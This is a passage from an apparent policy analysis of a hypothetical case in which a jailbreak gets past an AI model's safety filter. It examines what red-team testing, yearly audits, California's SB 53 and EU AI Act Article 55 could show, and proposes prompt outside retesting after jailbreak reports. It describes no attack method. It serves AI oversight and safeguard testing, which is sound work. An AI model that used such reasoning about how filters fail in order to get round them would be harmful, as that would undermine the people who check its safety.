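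Whether an attack test in January would have found the weakness depends mainly on the age of the technique. If the jailbreak was already public, competent testers would almost certainly have tried it, and the developer could have repaired the filter before anyone outside used the model. If the researchers invented it in March, the testers could easily have missed it. An unsuccessful attack shows only that those testers did not find a weakness in the time they had. Before testing starts, the developer and the testers should agree on how many attempts a test needs and what failure rate is acceptable.

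Testers would also need access to the right version of the model for each test. A version with few safeguards, like the one the EU Code makes available to some evaluators, helps them measure what a successful jailbreak would release. To judge the filter, they need the version that customers use, with the same settings. A test copy with a stricter filter would give misleading results.

By May, an attack test could quickly confirm whether the repair worked, but it would not show whether the developer had broken the law. Under SB 53, a failed filter does not breach this framework, because the developer promised only to test and review the filter. Starting the review three weeks after the researchers' report would breach it, and the auditor could establish that from the dates on the developer's records. If the developer had instead promised that the filter would resist expert attack for 100 hours,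 the state would need the audit to establish what the developer promised and the test to measure whether the filter achieved it. The test result would matter to the EU's AI Office whatever the developer had promised, because Article 55 requires the developer to mitigate the risk.

A yearly audit would also be slow to catch this failure. If the audit had finished in March, the next auditor might not look at the filter until almost a year after the jailbreak appeared. Running full attack tests every week would be expensive, and there are too few skilled testers to test every model that often. A cheaper solution is for the developer to promise in its framework that outside testers will retest the safeguards within days of any credible report of a jailbreak. The retest would show whether the model was still vulnerable, and the next auditor could easily check that it had happened on time.
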